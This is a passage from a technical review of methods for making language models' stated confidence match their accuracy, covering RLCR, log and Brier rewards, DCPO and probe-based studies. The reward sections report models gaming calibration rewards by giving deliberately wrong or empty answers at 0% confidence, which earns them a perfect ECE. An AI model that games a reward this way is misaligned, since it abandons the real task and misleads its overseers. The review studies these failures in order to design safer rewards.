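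The full method uses the probe to estimate how likely the model is to solve a problem, then sets the dial to the $\alpha$ that should produce that confidence, based on a curve fitted on other questions. On MATH, steering lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. The probability of the predicted answer had an ECE of about 0.7 for all three models, so token probability would again have been a bad target.

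These figures are not comparable with the ECEs in the training studies. The confidence for each question is an average over 50 steered replies, and the outcome is the share of 50 attempts that were right. Someone who asks once sees a single rating, which may be far from the average. The model also gives the rating without solving the problem, so the rating applies to the question rather than to a particular answer, and a user can't use it to identify which of two attempts at the same problem went wrong.

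The study doesn't report accuracy before and after steering. The model solves the problem in a separate, unsteered run, so steering doesn't change its answers. The researchers separated the runs because steering a reply that contained both the confidence and the solution lowered accuracy, and stronger steering lowered it more. They don't report how much accuracy fell.

They link this damage to what they call reasoning contamination. When Qwen only had to rate its confidence, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the directions were largely opposed. The instruction to do both tasks seems to be enough to cause this, so "reasoning" may be the wrong word. The combined prompt asks for the rating before the solution,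 and the study takes its activations from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning.

If the two tasks interfere in this way, that might also help explain the accuracy changes in Direct Confidence Alignment, where one short reply held both the answer letter and the confidence number. A developer can avoid the risk by asking for confidence in a second pass, though this means generating more text. Steering already requires access to the activations and a trained probe, so a developer could show the user the probe's estimate instead.

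## Training stated confidence to match correctness

The best training target Xi and colleagues tested came from a probe trained on graded answers. A developer who has graded answers can also train a model's stated confidence directly on whether its answers are right, without using an internal signal.

Some training methods score only the stated confidence and take the answer as given. Others score the whole reply, so a model can improve its calibration by changing its answers, even by making them worse.

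### Scoring only the confidence

*ConfTuner* takes the answer as given. The model answers a question and states its confidence as a percentage, and an answer key supplies the outcome $y$, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. At the point where the percentage appears, the network has a probability for every number from 0 to 100. If $w_i$ is the probability of writing the number $i$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{100} w_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

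This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its number from those probabilities. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model that answers a certain kind of question correctly 67% of the time gets the lowest loss by putting all the probability on "67". The researchers don't have to work out that figure before training, whereas Lin and colleagues did for GPT-3.

The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, and tested them on it and four other datasets. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral-8B and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen2.5-7B. On HotpotQA alone, Llama's ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041. Most of that improvement must come from changes in the reported confidence, because better answers alone could have produced it only if accuracy had risen by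 about 44 points, and the loss doesn't reward better answers.

### Why a reward for calibration can change the answers

Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several replies to a question, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes the replies with higher rewards more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each reply's reward with the average for the same question. In its usual form, it applies that comparison equally to every token in the reply, including the reasoning, the answer and any stated confidence.

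In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a lucky guess at 100% gets as much as a well-founded answer. A developer might replace this reward with the Brier penalty, $-(s-y)^2$, where $s$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model would then get −0.04 for a right answer at 80% confidence, but 0, the maximum, for a deliberately wrong answer at 0%.

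Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried this on a model already trained with RLVR. The model soon wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy and ECE were both zero. When they applied the same reward only to the tokens that discuss and state confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, close to the starting model's 63.0%.

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds the Brier penalty to the reward for correctness:

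$$R = y - (s - y)^2.$$

If an answer is right with probability $p$, the expected Brier penalty is $(s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The expected reward is therefore

$$p - (s-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (s-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $s$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right, and it is then $p^2$. Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, the best answer is the one most likely to be right. With honest confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, one with a 30% chance has 0.09, and one that is certain to be wrong has 0.

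The result describes the best possible model, and a model in training may be far from it. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in an answer that has a 30% chance of being right. Its expected reward is 0.09 − 0.4225, or about −0.33, so it would do better to give a throwaway answer at 0% confidence, for a reward of 0. In general, an answer gets a higher expected reward than the throwaway only if its stated confidence is less than twice its chance of being right. Keeping the answer and lowering the confidence to 30% would get the highest reward of the three, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this solution first.

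The formula also weakens the incentive to solve hard questions. At a stated confidence $s$, a right answer earns $1-(1-s)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-s^2$, so the difference is $2s$. This difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%, whereas under RLVR it is always 1. Once a model has learned to state low confidence on a type of question, it gets little extra reward for answering one correctly. GRPO normally rescales the rewards within each group of replies, which would offset some of this, but Damani and colleagues left that step out.

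### How the log score rewards wrong answers

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. Another is the log score, which penalises a right answer by $-\ln s$ and a wrong one by $-\ln(1-s)$. If a developer subtracts this penalty from the reward for correctness, the best confidence is still $s = p$. The expected reward is then

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p) = p - H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of an outcome with probability $p$. This reward doesn't always rise with $p$:

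| Chance that the answer is right | Reward with the Brier penalty | Reward with the log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A model that states its confidence honestly earns a negative reward for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. In those cases, it would earn more by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

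Damani and colleagues built a small task to test this. The prompt lists up to five draws from five options whose probabilities are hidden, and the model predicts the next draw or answers "−1", which is always wrong. After training with the log penalty, the model answered "−1" with 0% confidence on nearly every question, which gave it zero accuracy but a perfect ECE and Brier score. With the Brier penalty, it kept predicting the next draw and reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02.

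On HotpotQA, they found no such collapse. Accuracy with the log penalty was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier penalty.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe in general. Let $f(s)$ be the reward for a right answer given with confidence $s$, and $g(s)$ the reward for a wrong one. Honesty pays if the expected reward, $p f(s) + (1-p) g(s)$, is highest at $s = p$. At that peak, small changes in the stated confidence make no difference, so the honest reward changes with $p$ at the rate

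$$f(p) - g(p).$$

More accurate answers therefore always get a higher reward if, at every level of confidence, a right answer gets more than a wrong one. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, only the lowest allowed confidence needs checking. RLCR barely meets the condition, because both rewards are zero at 0% confidence. The log penalty doesn't meet it, because a right answer at a confidence near 0% gets a large negative reward. Doubling RLCR's Brier penalty also breaks the condition, since the honest reward becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative below 50%.

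Tan and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards. Their datasets included HotpotQA, a version of it with two source documents removed at random, and the maths problem sets BigMath and DeepMath. The table shows accuracy on some of them.

| Reward | HotpotQA | HotpotQA with documents removed, easy | The same, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 39.4% |
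| With the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 38.0% |
| With twice the Brier penalty | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| With the log penalty | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| With 0.19 times the log penalty | 65.4% | 62.7% | 20.9% | 31.4% | 40.6% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 64.4% | 61.1% | 19.2% | 31.7% | 22.6% |

The log penalty did the least harm on HotpotQA, where the model could get about 66% right. It made accuracy collapse on DeepMath, where correctness-only training had reached 39% to 53%, depending on difficulty. This fits the 65% threshold fairly well. In some replies the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But the penalty should have given the model just as strong an incentive to give up on hard BigMath questions, where its success rate was about 32%, and accuracy on them fell by only 5 points.

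Damani and colleagues used the log penalty on similar HotpotQA data without a collapse, though with a larger model. An unsafe reward therefore makes the exploit possible, but a given training run may not lead to it. Reducing the weight of the log penalty removes the problem for all but the lowest confidences. At a weight of 0.19, giving up increases the reward only for answers with less than about a 1.3% chance of being right. Accuracy at that weight was about the same as with correctness-only training.

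The hybrid reward in the last row passes every theoretical test, yet it lowered accuracy on DeepMath by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 2 points for RLCR's reward. At low confidence, a correct answer raises the hybrid reward only about half as much as it raises RLCR's. A weak incentive to solve hard problems could explain the drop in accuracy, though Tan and colleagues did not test this.

### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

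For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. A third of the questions had both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third had one and a third had neither, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. In the RLCR prompt, the researchers asked the model for its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

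They trained another copy with RLVR, without asking it to state its confidence. At test time, they appended a request to its reply for a confidence number from 0 to 100. They also repeated the experiment with 15,000 maths problems. "Other tasks" in the table are six datasets for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models. These cover trivia, science, common sense and the subject the other group of models had trained on.

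| Training | Accuracy on the trained task | ECE | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths: RLVR | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
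| Maths: RLCR after a supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

On the trained tasks, RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points lower than RLVR's, well within the margin of error of about 3 points for each model. With two other models trained on HotpotQA, RLCR's accuracy was again slightly lower, by 0.4 points for OLMo-2-7B and 0.9 for Qwen3-8B.

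The results on other tasks are less consistent. After HotpotQA training, RLCR's average accuracy was 2.3 points higher than RLVR's, and almost all of that difference came from two maths datasets. On MATH-500, for example, RLCR scored 45.4% and RLVR 38.6%. The untrained model had scored 46.8%, so RLCR's advantage there came from losing less accuracy in training. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR did 1.5 points worse than RLVR on other tasks, and with Qwen3-8B the two were level. After maths training, RLCR's average was 1.6 points lower than RLVR's, mainly because of GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions on which RLCR scored 43.3% and RLVR 50.0%. These results don't show that rewarding calibration generally makes a model more accurate on unfamiliar tasks.

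The warm-up model's accuracy fell the most in the table, to 43.8%, but much of the drop came from a formatting error. Before reinforcement learning, Damani and colleagues had fine-tuned this model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, to make its own analyses more specific. After reinforcement learning, on tasks outside maths, the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. When they added an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there, accuracy rose to 49.8% and ECE rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21.

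The reward mattered much more than the request to analyse uncertainty. When the RLVR model got the same request, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 and an accuracy of 61.7%, and its replies were less than half as long. RLCR also raised the AUROC of stated confidence on HotpotQA to 0.69, from 0.50 with RLVR, so it did more than lower every stated confidence by the same amount. Damani and colleagues could then use the confidences to weight votes among several answers.

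An ECE of 0.21 on other tasks is still poor. The HotpotQA model was overconfident on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, where it got 12% right and had an ECE of 0.34. It was underconfident on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30. The RLVR model had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, because it stated close to 100% confidence on everything and got 91% of those questions right.

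### How RLVR produces overconfidence

The RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA, 0.37, equals its error rate. On the other tasks the two are nearly equal, at 0.46 and 46.1%. This is expected from a model that states about 100% confidence every time, because its ECE depends entirely on how many answers it gets right. Training lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly changed and ECE went up.

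The internal signal can also become inflated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that during RLVR on maths problems, Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance between replies fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The paper doesn't specify the kind of confidence, but the accompanying calibration scores match those for its token-based measure. A developer who aligned the model's stated confidence with that measure after RLVR would teach it to write "98%" almost every time.

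The study's theoretical explanation is that RLVR rewards a model for putting more probability on replies that turn out to be right, and gives it no reward for keeping alternatives open. According to the study's first proposition, the best model under RLVR always gives the same reply to a question. The proof supports only the weaker claim that RLVR allows this without requiring it, because any mixture of right replies earns the same reward.

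High confidence is appropriate on a question the model always gets right, but it becomes a problem if it carries over to questions the model gets wrong. The study argues that it will carry over, because a network's probabilities change smoothly between similar inputs, while the correctness of an answer can change abruptly.

### The claim that accuracy and calibration conflict

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also argues that methods like RLCR face a built-in conflict, because improving the calibration of an overconfident model pulls against improving its accuracy. For one question, let $A$ be the share of the model's replies that are right and $C$ their average confidence. Let $r$ be 1 for a right reply and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the reply's confidence. Training moves the weights along a gradient, the direction in which an objective improves fastest. The proof takes the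 gradient for higher accuracy and the gradient for a lower calibration loss $\ell(C, A)$, and shows that their inner product is

$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\text{Cov}(r, \phi).$$

The inner product uses a geometry suited to probability distributions. If it is negative, a small step towards one goal moves the model away from the other. It is negative if the model is overconfident ($C > A$), the loss grows as an overconfident model becomes more confident, and more confident replies are more often right. Intuitively, a model can lower its average confidence by giving its confident replies less often, but those replies are more likely to be right.

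A model that states its confidence can also keep its answers and state lower confidence in them. A negative inner product between the gradients of the two objectives doesn't rule this out, because some step improves both unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

The proof also treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence, although accuracy depends on the same weights. Better answers also close an overconfident model's gap. With the squared loss $\ell = (C-A)^2$, letting accuracy vary changes the inner product to

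$$2(C-A)\bigl[\text{Var}(r) - \text{Cov}(r,\phi)\bigr].$$

The covariance divided by the variance equals the average confidence in right replies minus the average confidence in wrong ones. This difference is at most 1, so the covariance can't exceed the variance, and the expression is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict in the proof therefore depends on holding the target fixed. Real training uses sampled rewards and follows neither formula exactly, so experiments are better evidence.

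The study's own method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), rewards the stated confidence separately from the rest of the reply. The reasoning and the answer get the usual reward for correctness. The confidence tokens get a penalty equal to the distance between the stated confidence and a target, which is the average of that reply's outcome and the share of right answers among eight replies to the same question. Both rewards still change the same network, but the confidence reward no longer gives direct credit to wrong answers.

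Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not a proper score. Suppose six of eight replies are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The target is then 0.875 for each right reply and 0.375 for each wrong one. If the model can't tell which replies are right, its best choice is to state 0.875 every time, because absolute error is lowest at the more common target. Its stated confidence is then 12.5 percentage points above its accuracy. When most replies are wrong, the stated confidence is too low for the same reason.

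### What the change of prompt cost

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* compares the methods on five maths benchmarks, using Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning mode off. GRPO here means training for correctness alone. The table shows accuracy on each benchmark, average accuracy and average ECE.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | AMC24 | Average | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
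| GRPO, no request for confidence | 90.4% | 42.5% | 29.2% | 76.1% | 63.9% | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, asked for confidence | 88.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% | 72.0% | 58.9% | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR, asked for confidence | 90.2% | 32.8% | 24.1% | 75.0% | 60.5% | 56.5% | 0.139 |

The first ECE is for token-based confidence and the other two are for stated confidence. The model trained with DCPO, which was also asked to state its confidence, averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128.

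When both models have to state their confidence, RLCR's average accuracy is 0.9 points below GRPO's. The gap is 3.9 points against the first GRPO result, which was measured without that request. Most of the larger gap therefore came with the change of prompt, which lowered the GRPO model's accuracy by 3 points. The untrained model's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 49.0% to 46.4%.

The average also hides differences between the benchmarks. With the same request, RLCR did better than GRPO on MATH-500 and both AMC sets. It did worse on the two hardest sets, by 7.2 points on AIME24 and 4.2 on AIME25. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so 7.2 points is about two questions, averaged over four runs. RLCR may have done worse on these sets because it gives too little reward for solving questions on which the model states low confidence, but two small test sets aren't enough to establish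 that.

Comparing the methods under the same prompt is somewhat unfair to GRPO, which trained without that prompt, while RLCR and DCPO trained with it. GRPO's 3-point loss may have come from the unfamiliar prompt. Training with the prompt while rewarding only correctness might have recovered those points, but the study didn't test this. DCPO's 60.8% shows that a model trained to state its confidence in the same reply can do so without losing accuracy.

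The study's comparison of DCPO with a version that combines the rewards is a better test of keeping them separate. In the combined version, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. This suggests that combining the rewards worsens both accuracy and calibration, at least with DCPO's confidence reward.

RLCR also did worse than GRPO on other tasks and models in this study. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, GRPO scored 32.0%, RLCR 26.7% and DCPO 31.4%. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, the scores were 36.3%, 28.8% and 36.5%, in the same order. The Llama result is less likely to be due to chance, because the test has 500 questions. But if GRPO was again not asked for its confidence, part of these gaps may also be due to the prompt. RLCR lost much more accuracy here than in the experiments by Damani and colleagues, who used different models, training data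 and settings.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to recover the lost accuracy by asking the model for two numbers, its confidence in its reasoning, $v$, and its confidence in its answer, $s$. They keep RLCR's reward and subtract a further penalty:

$$\lambda_{+}(s - v)^2 \ \text{if the answer is right}, \qquad \lambda_{-}\,v^2 \ \text{if it is wrong}.$$

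The first part rewards a model for being about as confident in its reasoning as in its answer when the answer is right. The second penalises confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Nobody checks the reasoning during training, so a right answer reached through faulty steps still counts as a success.

The table shows accuracy in four training runs, the first three on maths problems. "Other tasks" are question types the model did not train on.

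| Model | Trained task: RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC | Other tasks: untrained | RLVR | RLCR | RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% | 43.5% | 47.6% | 46.0% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 51.4% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% | 46.0% | 40.5% | 42.1% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA | 56.3% | 54.7% | 55.1% | 45.4% | 39.5% | 43.6% | 45.4% |

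On the trained tasks, RLCR was less accurate than RLVR in every run, by 0.6 to 7.4 points. RL-ARC recovered some of the loss, from almost none with Qwen3-8B to 4.6 points with Llama. On other tasks, RLCR was more accurate than RLVR in three of the four runs. In those three, RLVR had left the model less accurate than it was before training. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model showed the same pattern on MATH-500. Penalising overconfidence may limit the damage that training on one subject does to performance on others, but neither study isolates the cause.

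RL-ARC also had the lowest ECE on other tasks in all four runs, for example 0.16 compared with 0.20 for RLCR with the first Qwen2.5-7B model. Some of this probably comes from a general lowering of confidence. If $\lambda_{+}$ and $\lambda_{-}$ have the same value $\lambda$ and the model chooses the best $v$, the answer confidence that earns the most is

$$s = \frac{p}{1 + \lambda p(1-p)},$$

which is below the true probability. With $\lambda = 1$, a model whose answer has a 50% chance of being right would do best to state 40%. That bias helps a model that would otherwise be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and would hurt one that was already well calibrated.

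Lee and Lee's test of the two parts is consistent with this. ECE on other tasks was 0.15 with only the penalty for wrong answers and 0.21, slightly worse than RLCR, with only the penalty for right answers. AUROC for this model was 0.54 with both RLCR and RL-ARC, so the stated confidence came closer to the model's accuracy but didn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones any better.

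## Whether training improves a model's knowledge of its own errors

Some training improves only calibration, but on HotpotQA, RLCR also raised the AUROC of stated confidence, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that its method, DCPO, spreads stated confidence more evenly than RLCR, but a model with evenly spread confidence can still be more confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones.

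When AUROC rises and the answers stay the same, stated confidence has become a better guide to the model's errors, but the model may not have learned anything new about them. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer, even though its repeated samples agree on some questions and scatter on others. Training could teach it to state less confidence where its samples would scatter, which is information it already had. Training could also teach it that it does badly on pharmacology and well on history. That would be new knowledge, but an outside observer could learn it from the same graded answers. Or training could change the network so that its activations separate right answers from wrong ones better than before, which would be new self-knowledge in the fullest sense.

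### Telling new knowledge from old

Probing a model's activations before confidence training shows how much information about its errors they already contain. For example, Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to state a probe's estimates, which came from activations the model already produced.

The probe has to read the original model, because fine-tuning can alter the signal. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, internal measures became worse at identifying right answers in 35 of 72 question-answering cases after ordinary fine-tuning. The probe's timing also matters. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares confidence stated before and after answering, on 1,800 samples in each subject area, and finds that confidence stated afterwards was a better guide in nearly all settings. The difference was usually modest but was largest in mathematics, where working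 through a problem seems to produce evidence about whether the answer is right. A probe that reads only the question would miss that evidence and overstate how much of the trained model's gain is new knowledge.

A probe can also be better calibrated than a model's stated confidence without revealing hidden knowledge of errors. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Forecasts given at 93% were right 70% of the time, and those given at 75% were right 44% of the time. Rescaling the stated probabilities could correct much of this overconfidence. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which studied a different task, probes detected that a model was computing from corrupted input, but the paper cautions that reading a model's state successfully does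 not guarantee being able to predict its behaviour.

Researchers test whether a model, A, has private information about its own errors by comparing it with another model, B. They train both on the same record of A's right and wrong answers to predict A's results on new questions. If A can draw on information about itself that the record lacks, it should predict better than B.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports this test for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU. When the models saw both the question and the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether Llama's answer was right. In another comparison, the two predicted either model's results about equally well. This suggests that the training mostly taught them to judge questions and answers, which the stronger model does better. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also finds that Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have no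 private access to their own behaviour when they learn to predict it, though it describes earlier results as mixed.

*Masked by Consensus* (2026) explains why equal scores don't rule out a private signal about a model's own errors. Models often fail on the same questions, so a classifier that detects Qwen's errors from Qwen's activations will also predict many of Llama's. This overlap could hide a signal that only Llama has. Testing only on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong would remove the overlap. An apparent advantage can also mislead, because in that study, a model that was better than its peers at predicting its own results was also better at predicting theirs.

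### From 0.04 to 0.73

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They held back whole categories for testing, so a model might be trained on surgery and pathology and tested on ophthalmology. On the held-back categories, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. It improved for every model and every dataset.

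The first figure is for a percentage that the model wrote, while the second is for the output of a probe, which the researchers trained together with a small set of added weights inside the network. They used the written percentage as the baseline because an untrained probe gives arbitrary values. The increase therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of reading activations directly. A probe trained on the unchanged network would have helped to separate these effects. Neither figure shows how well the trained model would state its confidence in words.

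The increase can't come from better answers, because the trained version can no longer answer questions. It only predicts the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option, which is what accuracy means here.

Yax and colleagues also calculated the original model's output consistency, a form of internal confidence based on how concentrated its probabilities are. With $H$ as the entropy of the probabilities over $M$ options, it is

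$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}.$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the 97% option is correct, but its accuracy on that question is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is not.

On the held-back medical subjects, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence after training correlated at 0.94 with consistency and at 0.81 with accuracy. It was high on many questions where the original model consistently chose the same wrong option. It never fell below 25%, the chance level, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

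These two correlations limit what the third, between consistency and accuracy in the original model, can be. If trained confidence correlates at $a$ with one quantity and at $b$ with the other, the correlation between those two must lie between

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}.$$

Here that means between about 0.56 and 0.96, and even the lower figure is far above the average of 0.04 for written confidence. So before any training, the model's option probabilities already contained much of the information that its written percentages lacked.

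The result was different on arithmetic, where the same model's trained confidence correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and at 0.84 with consistency. By the same formula, consistency and accuracy correlated at no more than about 0.91, so training had added information about accuracy that consistency alone could not provide.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-back arithmetic category was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the models had trained on harder multiplication and on addition and subtraction of similar size. History and philosophy are much less similar to the academic subjects in the training set.

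Tests across datasets support this. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on academic and medical questions. The confidence of models trained on academic or medical questions tracked consistency on every dataset. The researchers also used a numerical representation of the text to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more trained confidence shifted from tracking accuracy towards tracking consistency (correlation 0.49).

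The models learned to follow consistency early in training, on both training and test questions. Later, on academic and medical subjects, they learned to predict their accuracy on the training questions almost perfectly. This did not carry over to the held-back subjects, so they had evidently learned which training questions they got wrong.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network, the average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55. Trained confidence still followed consistency on academic and medical questions, so it is unlikely that the probe had merely picked up the option probabilities computed at the end of the network. On arithmetic, confidence had correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency, but the difference between the two correlations fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

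Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking a first-person form of metacognition because the model uses a property of its own state. Accuracy tracking is third-person because the model learns how often it is right on certain topics, as an observer would. On this account, the part of the gain that carries over to new subjects comes mostly from the model reporting information it already had. The knowledge it gains from training applies only to particular topics, and an observer might have learned it too.

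Some of the gain on arithmetic may also come from the network getting better at multiplication, rather than at knowing its own errors. It was trained on 108,000 arithmetic questions, and predicting the probability of the correct option is easier for a network that can work out which option is correct. Asking the trained network to solve the problems wouldn't settle this, because it has lost the ability to answer.

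### Learning to state agreement between samples

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* studies versions of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B trained to put their confidence into words, which Yax and colleagues' trained models never do. For each training question, the researchers sampled ten answers, took the most common one, right or wrong, and recorded the share of samples that gave it. They then looked up how often answers with that level of agreement were correct and used that accuracy, plus a little noise, as the target confidence. On MMLU-Pro, for example, agreement of eight in ten might correspond to an accuracy of 35%, so the model would learn to state about 35%.

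The table shows results on new questions from the dataset each model trained on. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems. The last column gives the AUROC of agreement among ten samples from the untrained model.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MMLU-Pro | 30% → 33% | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GSM8K | 21% → 21% | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.80 |
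| GPT-4.1-mini, TriviaQA | 49% → 50% | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU-Pro | 38% → 45% | 0.51 → 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GSM8K | 29% → 28% | 0.62 → 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, TriviaQA | 64% → 64% | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.80 |

GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose by one point on average, which could be chance, so changes in its answers contributed little to its AUROC gains. Llama's accuracy rose by seven points on MMLU-Pro, which may be because it was trained on the most common answers, and 45% of those were correct.

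In five of the six rows, the trained model's stated confidence still predicts correctness less well than agreement between the untrained model's samples. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from partly reporting a signal the model already had. The exception is GPT-4.1-mini on TriviaQA, where training may have drawn on other information or smoothed out the noise in a count of only ten samples. Small differences between the two AUROCs mean little because stated confidence is scored on one new reply and agreement on the most common of ten.

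The researchers also gave the models pairs of questions and asked them to choose the one they were more likely to get right, then answer both. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini chose correctly in 75% of the maths pairs in which it got exactly one question right. The AUROC of its stated confidence on single maths problems, which can be read the same way, was 0.53. The model evidently used information when comparing questions that it did not express in its stated confidence. The pairs were somewhat easier than random ones, because the researchers only paired questions with different levels of sample agreement. Llama had no such advantage on maths, with 58% for pairs and 0.62 for single problems.

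### Transfer between tasks and subjects

Training GPT-4.1-mini on one task that required judging its own errors did not help it with another. On three datasets that neither trained model had seen in training, learning to compare questions and choose the one it would get right changed the AUROC of its stated confidence by −0.02. Training on single questions did not change, on average, how well it made those choices. A better general estimate of its errors should have helped with both tasks. The researchers conclude that the model learned a separate routine for each.

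Training on both tasks together raised the AUROC of stated confidence on the new datasets by a further 0.03 for both models. GPT-4.1-mini chose the question with the higher sample agreement in 73% of pairs, up from 67% with comparison training alone, while Llama's rate fell from 69% to 66%.

Gains from single-question training carried over to new subjects but were smaller there. After GPT-4.1-mini trained on all three datasets, its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA, from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal ones. ECE improved on the medical and legal questions but worsened on TruthfulQA, from 0.10 to 0.18. The model made many mistakes on the training sets, so it may have learned to state confidence that was too low for TruthfulQA, where it got about 80% of the questions right.

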